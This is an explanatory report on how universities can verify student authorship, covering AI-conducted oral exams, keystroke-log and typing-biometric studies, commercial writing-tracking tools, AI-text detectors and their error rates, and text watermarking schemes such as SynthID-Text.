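AI can also conduct an oral exam, asking follow-up questions based on the student's answers. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes such an exam in a New York University course on AI products. Students in the course had been submitting good written analyses, but many could not explain a single decision from their own work when questioned in class.

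Three AI agents conducted the exam. One checked the student's identity, another asked about the student's project, and the last discussed a business case from the course. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 then independently graded the transcript on five criteria, each worth up to four points. Each model then received the others' scores and reasons and could revise its own. Claude produced the final grade.

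The researchers measured how well the three models agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers conventionally treat 0.80 as good.

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students examined | 36 | 37 |
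| Alpha before the models read each other's assessments | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Alpha afterwards | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Grading cost per exam | $0.29 | $0.96 |
| Students who said it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Students who found the examiner fair | 33% | 56% |

*Results from Ipeirotis and Rizakos. The last three rows come from voluntary surveys with 30 and 32 respondents.*

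The higher alphas do not come from independent judgements, because each model had already seen the others' scores. In the first group, Gemini initially scored exams 3.3 points out of 20 higher than Claude, and most of that gap closed after the models read each other's assessments. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models were responding to evidence, since the models quoted the transcript to justify changes, but cannot rule out that the scores simply drifted together. Models can also agree on a wrong grade. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first 36 exams, and the instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most generous model. The instructor then accepted most of the lower scores after reading the stricter models' evidence, so the instructor's grading was not a blind check.

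Ipeirotis and Rizakos call their paper a field report, and it did not measure how well the exam detects outsourced work. They did not know which students, if any, had submitted someone else's work, so nobody can calculate the exam's sensitivity or specificity from the results. Low scores can also have causes other than outsourcing. The first group averaged 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, and the instructors decided that they had spent too little class time on the topic. After they changed the syllabus, the next group averaged 2.70.

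The evidence on cost is stronger. A $99 monthly subscription covered the voice system, and a 30-minute exam beyond the subscription's limits would cost about $3.40. The researchers estimate that two human graders for the first 36 students would have cost $750, or about $21 per student. They spent four to eight hours writing the questions and marking criteria for a new exam, and a human examiner might need as long.

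### Authors who cannot answer

Honest students may fail to explain their work because they never fully understood it. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked students in an open online programming course about small programs they had written. One third struggled to explain their own code. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since they had just submitted the programs. Some may have had help, but beginners can also get a program to work by trial and error.

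Even experienced authors can score poorly on questions about their own papers. Three of the 31 researchers in the study by Payan and colleagues scored lower on their own paper than on an unfamiliar one. Three got questions about parts a co-author had handled, which could also happen to students who submit group work. Another scored zero on the background questions because a mentor had helped with the statistics. The grader also rejected one researcher's account of something that researcher had invented.

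Anxiety and difficulty with language can hide what a student understands. Brownlie's *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating* cites a German study in which university students felt more anxious in oral exams than in written ones. Practice might help, but all nine survey respondents at New York University who had taken an oral exam before found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. An international student there said the difficulty was sometimes expressing thoughts in English under pressure rather than knowing the material. However, some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the AI examiner less stressful than a typical exam.

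Examiners can add to these problems. The AI examiner asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, until a software check reduced this to 11%. It also interrupted students who had paused to think. Human examiners vary in how many questions they ask and how harshly they grade. Brownlie describes research on Norwegian school exams in which the same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50. At Ohio State, the instructor graded so much more harshly than the two teaching assistants that Brown and Jayakumar raised the marks of everyone the instructor had examined.

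Universities can reduce these effects with agreed follow-up questions, time to think, practice sessions and a written alternative for students who cannot take a spoken exam. Brownlie suggests that students hand in an annotated draft and then talk about it for five minutes, explaining one source they chose and one change they made. Students would also have less time to forget their work if the conversation took place soon after submission.

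### Buyers who can answer

A student who buys an essay can study it before being questioned about it. Since the Manitoba trial, the same researchers have run laboratory experiments in which people took Auth+ quizzes on their own writing, someone else's or AI-generated text. Quesnel and Stoesz report preliminary results indicating that people who study an outsourced text beforehand can score high enough to pass as its author. A cloze test could have the same weakness, since it too depends on remembering words. Its trial did not test for this, because the non-authors had no reason to memorise anything.

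*Cognitive Detection of Authentic Student Authorship with AI* (2025), which Auth+ co-wrote with university researchers, describes a trial in which five students took quizzes on their own writing, on text they had memorised and on text they had never seen. This is the right comparison for this problem, but five students are too few to establish error rates.

Open questions are harder to prepare for. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a scripted answer fails after one or two follow-up questions, but they did not test this. An examiner can also make preparation easier by being predictable. They instructed their AI examiner to choose a business case at random from a list of eight, but in the first week it chose the same one in six of seven exams. They later had ordinary software make the random choice.

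Remote sessions also allow someone else, or a second AI system, to supply the answers. Students at New York University took the exam at home and had to record themselves. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that the video and transcript might not expose a student who fluently repeated supplied answers. Schaffer is confident that you can't "AI your way through an oral exam", which is more plausible for his own students because they speak to an instructor in person.

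Typed exams have the same problem. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) describes an AI examiner that asks four or five questions about an essay and estimates how likely the student is to have written it. Church and his co-authors warn that students could paste in a chatbot's answers, and recommend supervised rooms with secure computers. Their only demonstration used a theology essay that Drake wrote as an Oxford undergraduate in 2012. Drake answered the questions, and the program estimated a 95% likelihood that he was the author. They did not test the program on anyone who had not written the essay, so it is unclear whether another well-informed theologian could have scored as high.

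### Whether understanding is enough

One reply is that a university should care about what students understand, not who typed the words. On this view, a student who studies a bought essay until they can answer any question about it has learned the material. Ipeirotis and Rizakos make this argument about students who rehearse exhaustively for their exam. The argument also fits the Ohio State course, whose objectives require students to apply methods and evaluate results themselves but do not forbid AI tools.

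The reply works less well when the essay is meant to develop other skills. A student can understand a finished essay without being able to find sources, plan an argument or write clearly. A student who outsourced the essay has also falsely claimed authorship, which is unfair to classmates who spent weeks on their own work. A university that wants to certify understanding can avoid much of this conflict by openly allowing help with the text and giving the marks for the conversation, as Schaffer does. If it wants to certify writing ability, it needs evidence of who wrote the text.

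Researchers have begun to face the same choice. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, requires a video with every submission to its 2027 meeting. The organisers introduced the requirement because, according to *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI tools have made it much easier for authors to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. They worry about talks by people who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

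STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear in a video and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help prepare the slides, but a human author must give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI in preparing the paper if they disclose any substantial use. It also requires named authors and public submissions, and limits each author to five papers.

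The rule requires authors to show that they understand the result, so someone who studied an AI-generated proof and explained it well would meet it, provided they disclosed how they had used AI. A recording is also easier to rehearse than a viva, because there are no follow-up questions and the presenter can start again. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so live questioning would be difficult to organise. Just watching a 20-minute video for each would take 555 hours.

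## Records of how a text was written

Drafts, file data and typing logs date from the writing itself, whereas in a viva a student has to reconstruct from memory how they wrote the work. These records are provenance evidence, meaning evidence of how a text came to exist, and they range from a name stored in a file to a log of every key the writer pressed.

### What files and systems store

A Word file stores an author name, a creation date and the total editing time. The author name helped expose the bought paper in the 2024 Toronto case. TEQSA's *Substantiating contract cheating* (2026), a guide from Australia's higher education regulator, also recommends that investigators look for changes in software between a student's assignments, and for job numbers that some large essay mills may leave in their files.

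The author name and editing time recorded in a file are easy to misread. An essay written on a borrowed laptop may carry the laptop owner's name, and if a student pastes finished work into a new file, that file may record only three minutes of editing for an essay that took three weeks to write. TEQSA expects a student who gives either explanation to be able to produce drafts. Many could, but a student who kept overwriting a single file on a friend's computer might have no earlier drafts.

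Word also stores less visible traces called revision save identifiers. It gives a new document a root code, which covers everything the writer enters before the first save, and gives text added later a different code. An essay written over ten sessions will therefore contain many codes. If 1,800 of its 2,000 words share one code, the writer probably pasted them in together, though the codes don't show whether the words came from an essay mill or from the student's own notes. Two files with the same root code probably began as the same document, which can link a draft to the final version or one student's file to another's.

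Online editors such as Google Docs save earlier versions automatically, so a teacher with access can see how an essay developed. University systems also record logins, which can help expose impersonation. TEQSA reports that some contract cheating services have logged in as students and completed whole degrees for them. Investigators can look for logins from two distant cities within an hour, or for several students' accounts in use at the same internet address. Such patterns can have innocent causes, such as travel, software that disguises a student's location, or a computer shared with housemates, so TEQSA treats them as reasons to investigate and says a few signals are not enough for a finding. It adds that universities rarely publish data on their investigations. Without such data, nobody can tell how often these signals appear in honest students' records.

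### Composing and copying

A keystroke log is far more detailed. It records when the writer pressed and released each key, and may also record the cursor's position. Thibault and Sorokin (2024) point out in *Biometric Key Logging in Authentic Learning Environments* that nobody can extract one from a finished essay. A university therefore has to start recording before the student starts writing.

Researchers divide the log into pauses, deletions, insertions (text added inside earlier text) and bursts, which are stretches of typing that end in a revision or a pause of two seconds or more. Someone composing stops before a sentence to decide what to say, and often goes back to revise what they wrote. Someone copying already has the sentence, so they read a few words, type them and look back at the source, sometimes in the middle of a word.

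Trezise, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Academic Misconduct Using Learning Analytics*, proposed detecting contract cheating by the difference between how students type when composing and when copying. They had 62 university students write an essay, copy out their own essay and copy out somebody else's. When composing, the students typed more slowly than when copying, in shorter bursts, with longer pauses and more revisions. A program that grouped the sessions by burst patterns and writing speed could accurately separate composing from both kinds of copying. A student who drafts an essay by hand and then types it up could therefore look like a student typing out a bought one.

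Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*. Before ChatGPT's release, they paid crowd workers in the United States to write argumentative essays in 30 minutes without reference materials. They chose 500 of the better essays and recruited a second group of workers to copy them word for word from the screen.

| Average per essay | Composed | Copied |
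|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause | 1.6 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Length of a pause before a sentence | 12.7 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Pauses inside words | 409 | 765 |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Share of typed text that survived | 82% | 95% |

*Results from Crossley and colleagues, counting any gap of at least 0.2 seconds as a pause.*

None of these measures would be safe to use alone, because writers vary so much. The standard deviation for insertions into composed essays was 36, larger than the average. Crossley and colleagues therefore gave 65 measures to a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on 70% of the essays and tested it on the rest, where it classified 297 of 300 correctly (99%).

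The paper gives two accounts of the three errors. In one, the program wrongly flagged one composed essay as a copy, and in the other, it wrongly flagged two. If 2% of submissions were copied out in this way, between 60% and 75% of the program's flags would be correct at these error rates. But the test included only about 150 composed essays, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be 4%, in which case only a third of the flags would be correct.

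The errors also suggest which honest writers are at risk. Crossley and colleagues describe two composed essays with no language errors and almost no insertions, one of which also had no deletions. The writers may have used an early AI model or planned each sentence before typing it, but the essays and logs don't show which.

Telling copying from composing is probably harder in coursework than in this experiment. The workers wrote in one short sitting, whereas a student may work on an essay for weeks, move between programs and type out quotations from books. The workers who copied also had no reason to hide it. Different people did the copying and the composing, so some of the measured difference may reflect differences between the two groups. Trezise and colleagues avoided this problem by having each student do all three tasks, but their sample was much smaller.

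### Copying with changes

A student might also reword a bought or generated text while typing it. Studies of this often report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (the field calls them recall and precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{positive predictive value} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{positive predictive value} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A perfect check has an F1 of 100%, but a useless one can still get a respectable score. If half the texts in a test are copied, a check that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a predictive value of 50%, which gives an F1 of 67%. F1 also falls as copied texts become rarer. A check with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an F1 of 90% when half the texts are copied, and 26% when 2% are.

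Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, recorded 34 students who wrote answers unaided and then copied out answers from ChatGPT, and another 90 who reworded the AI text instead. They added two older collections, in which people had composed some texts and retyped others, such as a speech by Steve Jobs. In their introduction, they report F1 scores of 64% to 96% for writers and texts that were not in the training data. The lowest score is no better than the score from flagging every text in a balanced test.

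| Test | Decision-tree programs | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Copied ChatGPT answers | 90–91% | 82% |
| Reworded ChatGPT answers | 76% | 87% |
| New writers, all four collections mixed | 97% | 69% |
| New topic | 80–82% | 67–76% |
| New collection | 63–88% | 54–71% |

*F1 scores from Mehta and colleagues.*

The decision-tree programs worked well on new writers but much less well on new topics or texts from a different collection. In one test, a program trained on the two older collections misclassified 95% of the texts in one class and 1% in the other, so it was putting nearly every text in the same class. Its F1 score was still 72%. A university that bought such a system would also be using it on students and assignments that differ from those in the training data.

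The neural network did better than the other programs on reworded text, with false positive and false negative rates of about 17.5% each. At a base rate of 2%, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, tested all three kinds of writing with the same people. Each of 69 students in Korea answered six questions unaided, six by rewording ChatGPT's answers and six by copying them out. A researcher was present and checked that they were rewording when asked to. For students whose writing was not used in training, the models identified 94 to 100% of the copied text but only 71 to 87% of the reworded text, depending on the program and measures used. They usually misclassified the remaining reworded text as the student's own work, which makes sense, since rewording also involves stopping to choose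 words and revising them.

The most accurate program flagged 85% of the reworded text and about 5% of the students' own. If 2% of submissions were reworded AI text, 26% of its flags would be correct. Eighteen fluent Korean speakers who saw only the finished answers did much worse, which shows that the logs contain information the text lacks. They correctly labelled 42% of the reworded texts and 49% of the copied ones, while guessing would have been right a third of the time.

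The difficulty of the question also affected accuracy. Roh and colleagues trained some programs on simple questions, such as naming two historical figures, and tested them on demanding ones, and vice versa. Accuracy fell below 72% for programs that relied on the exact timing of individual keys, but stayed between 81% and 87% for those that used pauses, bursts and deletions.

### Identifying the typist

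All of these programs are designed to detect copying, whoever is doing it. Typing biometrics is meant to identify the person at the keyboard from habits such as the time they take between two particular letters. In *Benchmark Keystroke Biometrics Accuracy From High-Stakes Writing Tasks* (2021), Choi, Hao and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS used keystroke logs from a real examination to test whether a system could tell if the same person had typed two essays. They reported an equal error rate of 4.7%, which means that when the threshold was set to make the two error rates equal, the system rejected 4.7% of genuine matches and accepted 4.7% of false ones.

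Such a check could help when somebody else logs in and does the work, as in the cases TEQSA describes. If 2% of sessions involved an impostor, about 29% of the alarms from a system with this error rate would be correct. The check would not help against a student who types out a bought essay, because the right person is typing. Like stylometry, it could also miss an impostor who has done the work from the first week, because the impostor will have supplied the reference sample.

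Biometrics works only if a person's typing stays much the same from one task to the next. Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features in Longitudinal Student Writing*, tested this on 8,576 writing sessions by 423 pupils at two American middle schools. The pupils wrote in Google Docs throughout a school year, producing stories, arguments, laboratory reports and class notes. The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation for each feature of the logs:

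$$\text{intraclass correlation} = \frac{\text{variance between students}}{\text{variance between students} + \text{variance within students}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that each pupil behaved identically every time, and a value of 0 would mean that knowing the pupil doesn't help predict the next session. Most of the 41 features scored at or near zero in all four groups of pupils. The main exceptions were timing features for word-level typing, such as the average time between keys within a word, which scored between 0.49 and 0.68 in three of the groups.

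This fits the ETS result, because how fast someone types within a word is the kind of habit that biometrics relies on. But the features that best separate composing from copying include revisions and pauses between ideas, which mostly depended on the task. A university should therefore be wary of accusing a student because a log has fewer deletions than the student's last one. The student may have found the second assignment easier or been writing up notes.

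The findings suggest that programs need training on many kinds of assignment. They don't undermine the experiments on copying, which compared each log with other people's logs rather than with the same writer's earlier ones. University students who write similar essays every term may have steadier habits than these pupils, who were in their early teens and did very varied work.

### What a log cannot show

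A log records how text entered a document, not where its ideas came from. If a student writes every sentence of an essay but gets the argument from a sister or the outline from a chatbot, the log will show genuine composing and no sign of the help.

The clearest trace is a large paste. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) examined typing logs from an introductory programming course that predates modern chatbots and found that only 0.2% contained an insertion of more than 100 characters. They also used 1,447 real sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with optional suggestions from GPT-3, and simulated another 400 in which someone pasted in nearly the whole text and edited it lightly. A random forest recognised almost all the simulated sessions and mistook only one real session for a simulated one.

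The result is less impressive than it sounds because, as Davalos and Zhang acknowledge, the two kinds of session were easy to separate partly because the simulated ones were built around large pastes. The real writers worked inside a special tool, so they had little reason to write elsewhere and paste. But the researchers note that students may draft in another program, dictate, work offline or use templates supplied by the teacher, all of which can produce the same sudden jump in a log.

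The program also had trouble distinguishing people who used the AI's suggestions from those who mostly declined them. The suggestions came in small pieces, at the writer's own pace. Reworking doesn't explain the difficulty, since 93% of the inserted characters survived into the final text. Davalos and Zhang see an advantage in this result, because a student who uses AI as permitted won't be flagged. But on a course that forbids AI, it means that checking the log misses a lot of misconduct. A watermark in the AI's text might show that a model was involved, but not how the student used it.

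Logs can also be falsified, so even a detailed one is not conclusive.

### Clarity and Authorship

Companies now sell tools that keep this kind of record. Turnitin Clarity gives students an online page where they can write and submit an assignment. It records revisions, active writing time and which passages the student typed or pasted, and a teacher can replay the drafts. If the teacher allows it, students can also use an AI assistant on the page, and the teacher can see how they used it.

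The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tried Clarity for two terms in early 2026. UCLA's suggested wording for course outlines told students that the tool does not monitor anything outside the writing page, detect AI writing or determine originality. The pilot has ended, but UCLA has not yet published its findings, so the pilot does not yet show whether Clarity catches outsourced work or prevents disputes.

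Grammarly Authorship works inside programs that students already use, such as Google Docs. Anna Mills, a college writing teacher, tried it before its release and described the results in *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly* (2024). The tool's report gives the time spent on a document, replays its creation and labels each passage by its apparent source. It labelled typed text "human-authored", including retyped AI text. It labelled text pasted from ChatGPT "AI-generated", even when Mills had written the passage herself and asked ChatGPT only to edit it. It labelled text pasted from Claude, a rival chatbot, "unverified".

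Mills would have preferred a label such as "Pasted from ChatGPT", which describes only what the software recorded and lets the reader judge authorship. Grammarly may have changed the labels since her test, but any product that turns a record of typing into a statement about authorship will have the same problem.

### Surveillance and protection

A full log keeps the sentences a writer deleted, the times they worked and how long they paused. Some students will find that intrusive even if they have nothing to hide. In an informal Twitter poll that Mills ran in January 2023, 58% of 248 people thought tracking the writing process was fine, and 42% thought it intrusive or inappropriate. Her followers are not a random sample, but a university could reasonably expect a sizeable minority of its students to object.

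Mills compares tracking with a common alternative, an essay written in class and supervised by a teacher. She asked another 287 people to imagine choosing between writing in class and writing elsewhere with every keystroke visible, and they split almost evenly. Tracking lets students choose when and where to work, but it also keeps a permanent copy of every sentence they abandon, which an exam invigilator does not.

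Requiring these records would also burden some students more than others. In Mills's test, Authorship marked dictated text as "unverified", which would make students who dictate because of a disability look suspicious. A student whose hands tire easily may pause in unusual places. Davalos and Zhang note that pauses and bursts differ between people writing in their first and second languages, and they want universities to measure false alarms in each group before using any such system. Students who draft on paper or have an unreliable internet connection would have to change how they work to produce an acceptable record.

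Tracking might still deter some cheating. Roh and colleagues describe an experiment by Hart, Mano and Edwards in an introductory programming course, where students had to submit keystroke logs with their code. These students said they were less tempted to plagiarise, and actual plagiarism fell slightly. Most viewed the system positively, but some became more anxious or worried about their privacy.

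A record of how an essay was written can protect a student under suspicion. Earlier drafts helped two of the students in the OIA's cases, and a log can provide the same kind of evidence in more detail. Suppose a panel thinks it equally likely that a student wrote an essay and that they reworded a chatbot's answer. The best program in the Korean study accepted 95% of students' own work and 15% of reworded AI text. If it accepts this student's log, the chance that the student wrote the essay rises from 50% to about 86%. This result can help a student who has already been accused, even though most alarms would be false if a university ran such a program on every submission.

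This protection depends partly on who controls the record. An Authorship report belongs to the writer, who can read it, add comments and decide whether to share it. Mills worried that Turnitin's system might not let students see the record first. Davalos and Zhang would require universities to tell students in advance what they record, and to show them the same timeline that teachers see. They would allow a flag to start a conversation but not to support a finding of misconduct. They also note that their measures need only the size and timing of changes, in some cases recorded as rarely as every 45 seconds, so a university would not have to store what students typed and deleted.

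Once most students can produce a voluntary log of their writing, a panel may start to distrust those who can't, which would make keeping a log less of a free choice. Mills requires her students to share their document history, but invites anyone uncomfortable with this to meet her and agree on another arrangement.

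## Tracing a text to an AI system

A typing log can show that 1,800 words of an essay arrived in one paste, but not where they came from. A university that suspects a chatbot needs to find out whether a machine wrote any of the text, which model wrote it, who asked for it, and whether the course allowed that use. AI-text detectors use only the wording, and can help answer only the first question. A watermark can also identify the company whose model produced the text. The university would need that company's records to learn who asked for it, and whether the use was allowed depends on the rules of the course.

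### Detectors that work from wording alone

One kind of detector relies on the way language models write. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next word a probability and usually picks a likely one. A detector can run a model over somebody else's text and record how likely each word was. Perplexity summarises the result. If $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ words that appear, then

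$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. A second sentence with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32 has a perplexity of 8. A detector that uses perplexity treats the first sentence as more likely to be AI-written because it is more predictable. Ochab, Matias and colleagues explain in *StylOch at PAN* (2025) that such methods need the model that wrote the text or a stand-in for it.

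People also write predictably, especially in a language they are still learning. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. Newer detectors may treat second-language writers more fairly, but a university would still need false positive rates for its own international students, because an average over all writers could hide a high rate for this group.

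The other kind of detector learns from examples. Ochab and colleagues collected more than 560,000 texts by people and AI models and counted several thousand features in each, such as short word sequences and grammatical patterns. They trained a program made of decision trees to separate the two groups. Other developers start with a language model and train it further on labelled texts, so it finds useful features by itself.

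Both kinds of detector work without a student's earlier writing, which authorship verification requires. They can't catch a human ghostwriter, though, because they should correctly classify the ghostwriter's essay as human writing.

Both kinds produce a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which to flag a text. In the table below, honest essays average 30 points and AI essays average 60. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

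| Flag essays that score above | Honest essays flagged | AI essays missed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 55 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 50% |

*Invented scores, for illustration.*

All four rows describe the same detector. A company can therefore make its false positive rate look excellent by raising the threshold, so a buyer also needs to know how much AI text the detector misses at that setting.

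### How often detectors are wrong

The first detectors released after ChatGPT did poorly. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (2023). None reached 80% accuracy, and most of the errors misclassified AI text as human-written.

The best detectors have improved a great deal since then. PAN, which also runs the plagiarism competitions described earlier, held an AI detection task in 2025 with essays, news and fiction. Some texts came from models not in the training data, and some had been altered to disguise their origin. Ochab and colleagues report results for their own entry, for the winning entry, and for a simple baseline that counts words, giving more weight to rarer ones.

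| Detector | AI texts missed | Human texts flagged | Predictive value if 2% are AI-written | Predictive value if 10% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 1.8% | 0.6% | 77% | 95% |
| Word-counting baseline | 9.3% | 10.6% | 15% | 49% |
| Ochab and colleagues | 15.0% | 12.4% | 12% | 43% |

*Error rates from Ochab and colleagues. The last two columns apply the formula for positive predictive value to them.*

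The three detectors performed very differently on the same task, so the choice of detector matters greatly. Most of the winner's flags would be correct even if only 2% of submissions were AI-written, whereas most flags from the other two would be wrong even at 10%. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram, a commercial detector, also did well, with error rates close to zero on medium-length and long passages.

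Small error rates add up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 0.6% of honest essays and a student submits forty, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.994^{40} \approx 21\%$$

This calculation assumes that each essay has the same independent risk of a false flag. If the errors are concentrated among students with unusually plain or formulaic prose, fewer students will be falsely flagged, but some of them will be flagged several times. A panel might then mistake the repeated flags for stronger evidence.

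Accuracy also depends on how closely a submission resembles the texts the detector was trained and tested on. Ochab and colleagues averaged several measures of performance into one score, which fell from 0.976 on data similar to their training texts to 0.897 in the final evaluation. In an earlier attempt, they trained a detector on tweets, legal documents and how-to articles and tested it on reviews and news. Its F1 score was 0.54, compared with 0.81 for the best entry.

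New models cause a similar problem. According to research that Ochab and colleagues cite, trained detectors cope fairly well with larger or smaller versions of a familiar model but less well with models from another family. Short texts and unfamiliar languages are also difficult. Even the instructions given to one model can affect how well detectors work. In *Stylometry Analysis of Human and Machine Text for Academic Integrity*, Albaqami, Ayub and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini write one set of paragraphs from a list of topics and another to fit the context of a person's text. Their classifiers did somewhat worse on the second set.

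Editing lowers accuracy too. The entry by Ochab and colleagues was right about 88% of the time on undisguised PAN texts, but only about 63% of the time on a separate collection of disguised texts. A student's honest revisions could also make AI text harder to recognise. The right answer is then less clear, since the student wrote part of the final version.

A panel can check a text match by reading the source beside the essay, but an AI detector gives it only a score or a list of features. Knowing that an essay contains phrases AI models tend to overuse does not help an honest student prove that they chose those phrases themselves.

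### Hiding a pattern in the choice of words

A watermark avoids this guesswork because the provider adds a recognisable pattern to the text as the model writes it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model chooses a token, a program uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the green tokens' scores, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would. The lists change with the preceding token, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a", and readers don't notice the pattern.

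Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text, without the prompt or the model. If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, then about γ of the tokens in an unwatermarked text will be green by chance. For a text with T tokens, of which g are green, the test is

$$z = \frac{g - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The top line is the number of green tokens above what chance would lead one to expect, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that number. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 130 of them green, and the green list holds half the vocabulary. Chance would give about 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so

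$$z = \frac{130 - 100}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} \approx 4.2$$

Fewer than one in 50,000 unwatermarked 200-token texts would have 130 or more green tokens. A 40-token text with the same share of green tokens has 26 and a z-score of 1.9, which chance would produce a few times in a hundred. The z-score is also lower when AI text makes up only part of an essay. If 100 of the 200 tokens are the student's own, and half of those are green by chance, the number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115 and the z-score falls to 2.1.

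The false alarm rate follows from the random lists, so it doesn't depend on whether the student has a large vocabulary or speaks English as a first language, which is a big advantage over detectors that judge style. But the formula treats tokens as independent, so a text that repeats the same phrases many times can score misleadingly high unless the program counts each repeated phrase only once. An essay that quotes a chatbot at length could also contain a real watermark, even if the student marked and cited the quotation properly.

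### How SynthID-Text differs

Google DeepMind published another method, SynthID-Text, in 2024. Google has since built it into Gemini and released it as open-source software, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic uses a version of it for its Claude models (Anthropic, *How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026).

The green-list method makes some words more likely than they would be under the model's usual probabilities. In the form Anthropic describes, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between suitable words. It draws several candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, the secret key and the last few words determine whether a candidate scores 0 or 1. The higher score wins, and a random draw breaks ties.

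With two candidates and one round, the effect is easy to calculate. In ordinary text, the words average a score of 0.5. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 0 only when both do, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average score is 0.75. If both candidates are the same word, the average stays at 0.5. With c as the probability that they are the same,

$$\text{average score} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1-c}{4}$$

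A detector with the key recalculates the scores and checks whether their average over the text is higher than expected by chance. Some passages carry almost no watermark because c in the formula is at or near 1. Anthropic points out that only "Mathematica" is correct after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so c is 1 and the watermark has no effect. Computer code often has to be exact too, so it generally carries a weaker watermark than prose. Similarly, a factual answer will be harder to identify than a reflective essay of the same length.

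Anthropic reports that watermarking did not affect the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in its internal tests. Google DeepMind had earlier applied the watermark to some of Gemini's answers to real users and found no statistically significant difference in how often they rated answers thumbs up or thumbs down. A difference too small for users to notice would matter little for this purpose.

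### What a detected watermark means

A watermark shows that a particular provider's model probably generated some of the words, but not that the ideas came from the model. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that people who use Claude only to clean up or translate their own press releases could end up with an AI mark on the text.

The risk depends on how much of the wording Claude changes. Anthropic says that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the writer's, and there may be too few corrections to detect. A translation carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word, so if a student wrote a full draft in their first language and had Claude translate it into English, the watermark would be as strong as if Claude had written the essay itself.

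This makes the positive predictive value of a watermark easy to misjudge. Suppose 20 students out of 1,000 submit essays Claude wrote, while another 180 use Claude to translate or redraft their own work on courses that allow it. A perfect detector correctly identifies all 200 texts as produced with Claude's help. But only 20 of those students broke the rules, so the detector's predictive value for misconduct is 10%. A university could improve on this by asking students to declare how they used AI and investigating watermarks that contradict the declaration.

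The absence of a detectable watermark doesn't show that the student wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons a text from Claude might have no detectable mark, including that it is short, that someone has edited it heavily, or that Claude wrote it before Anthropic added watermarking to that model. The student may also have used another company's model, whose output Anthropic's key can't identify, or hired a person.

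### Whose models carry a watermark

Anthropic watermarks text wherever it offers the supported models, including through other companies' cloud services. These models now range from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, although six of the older ones may not carry the watermark reliably under every setting.

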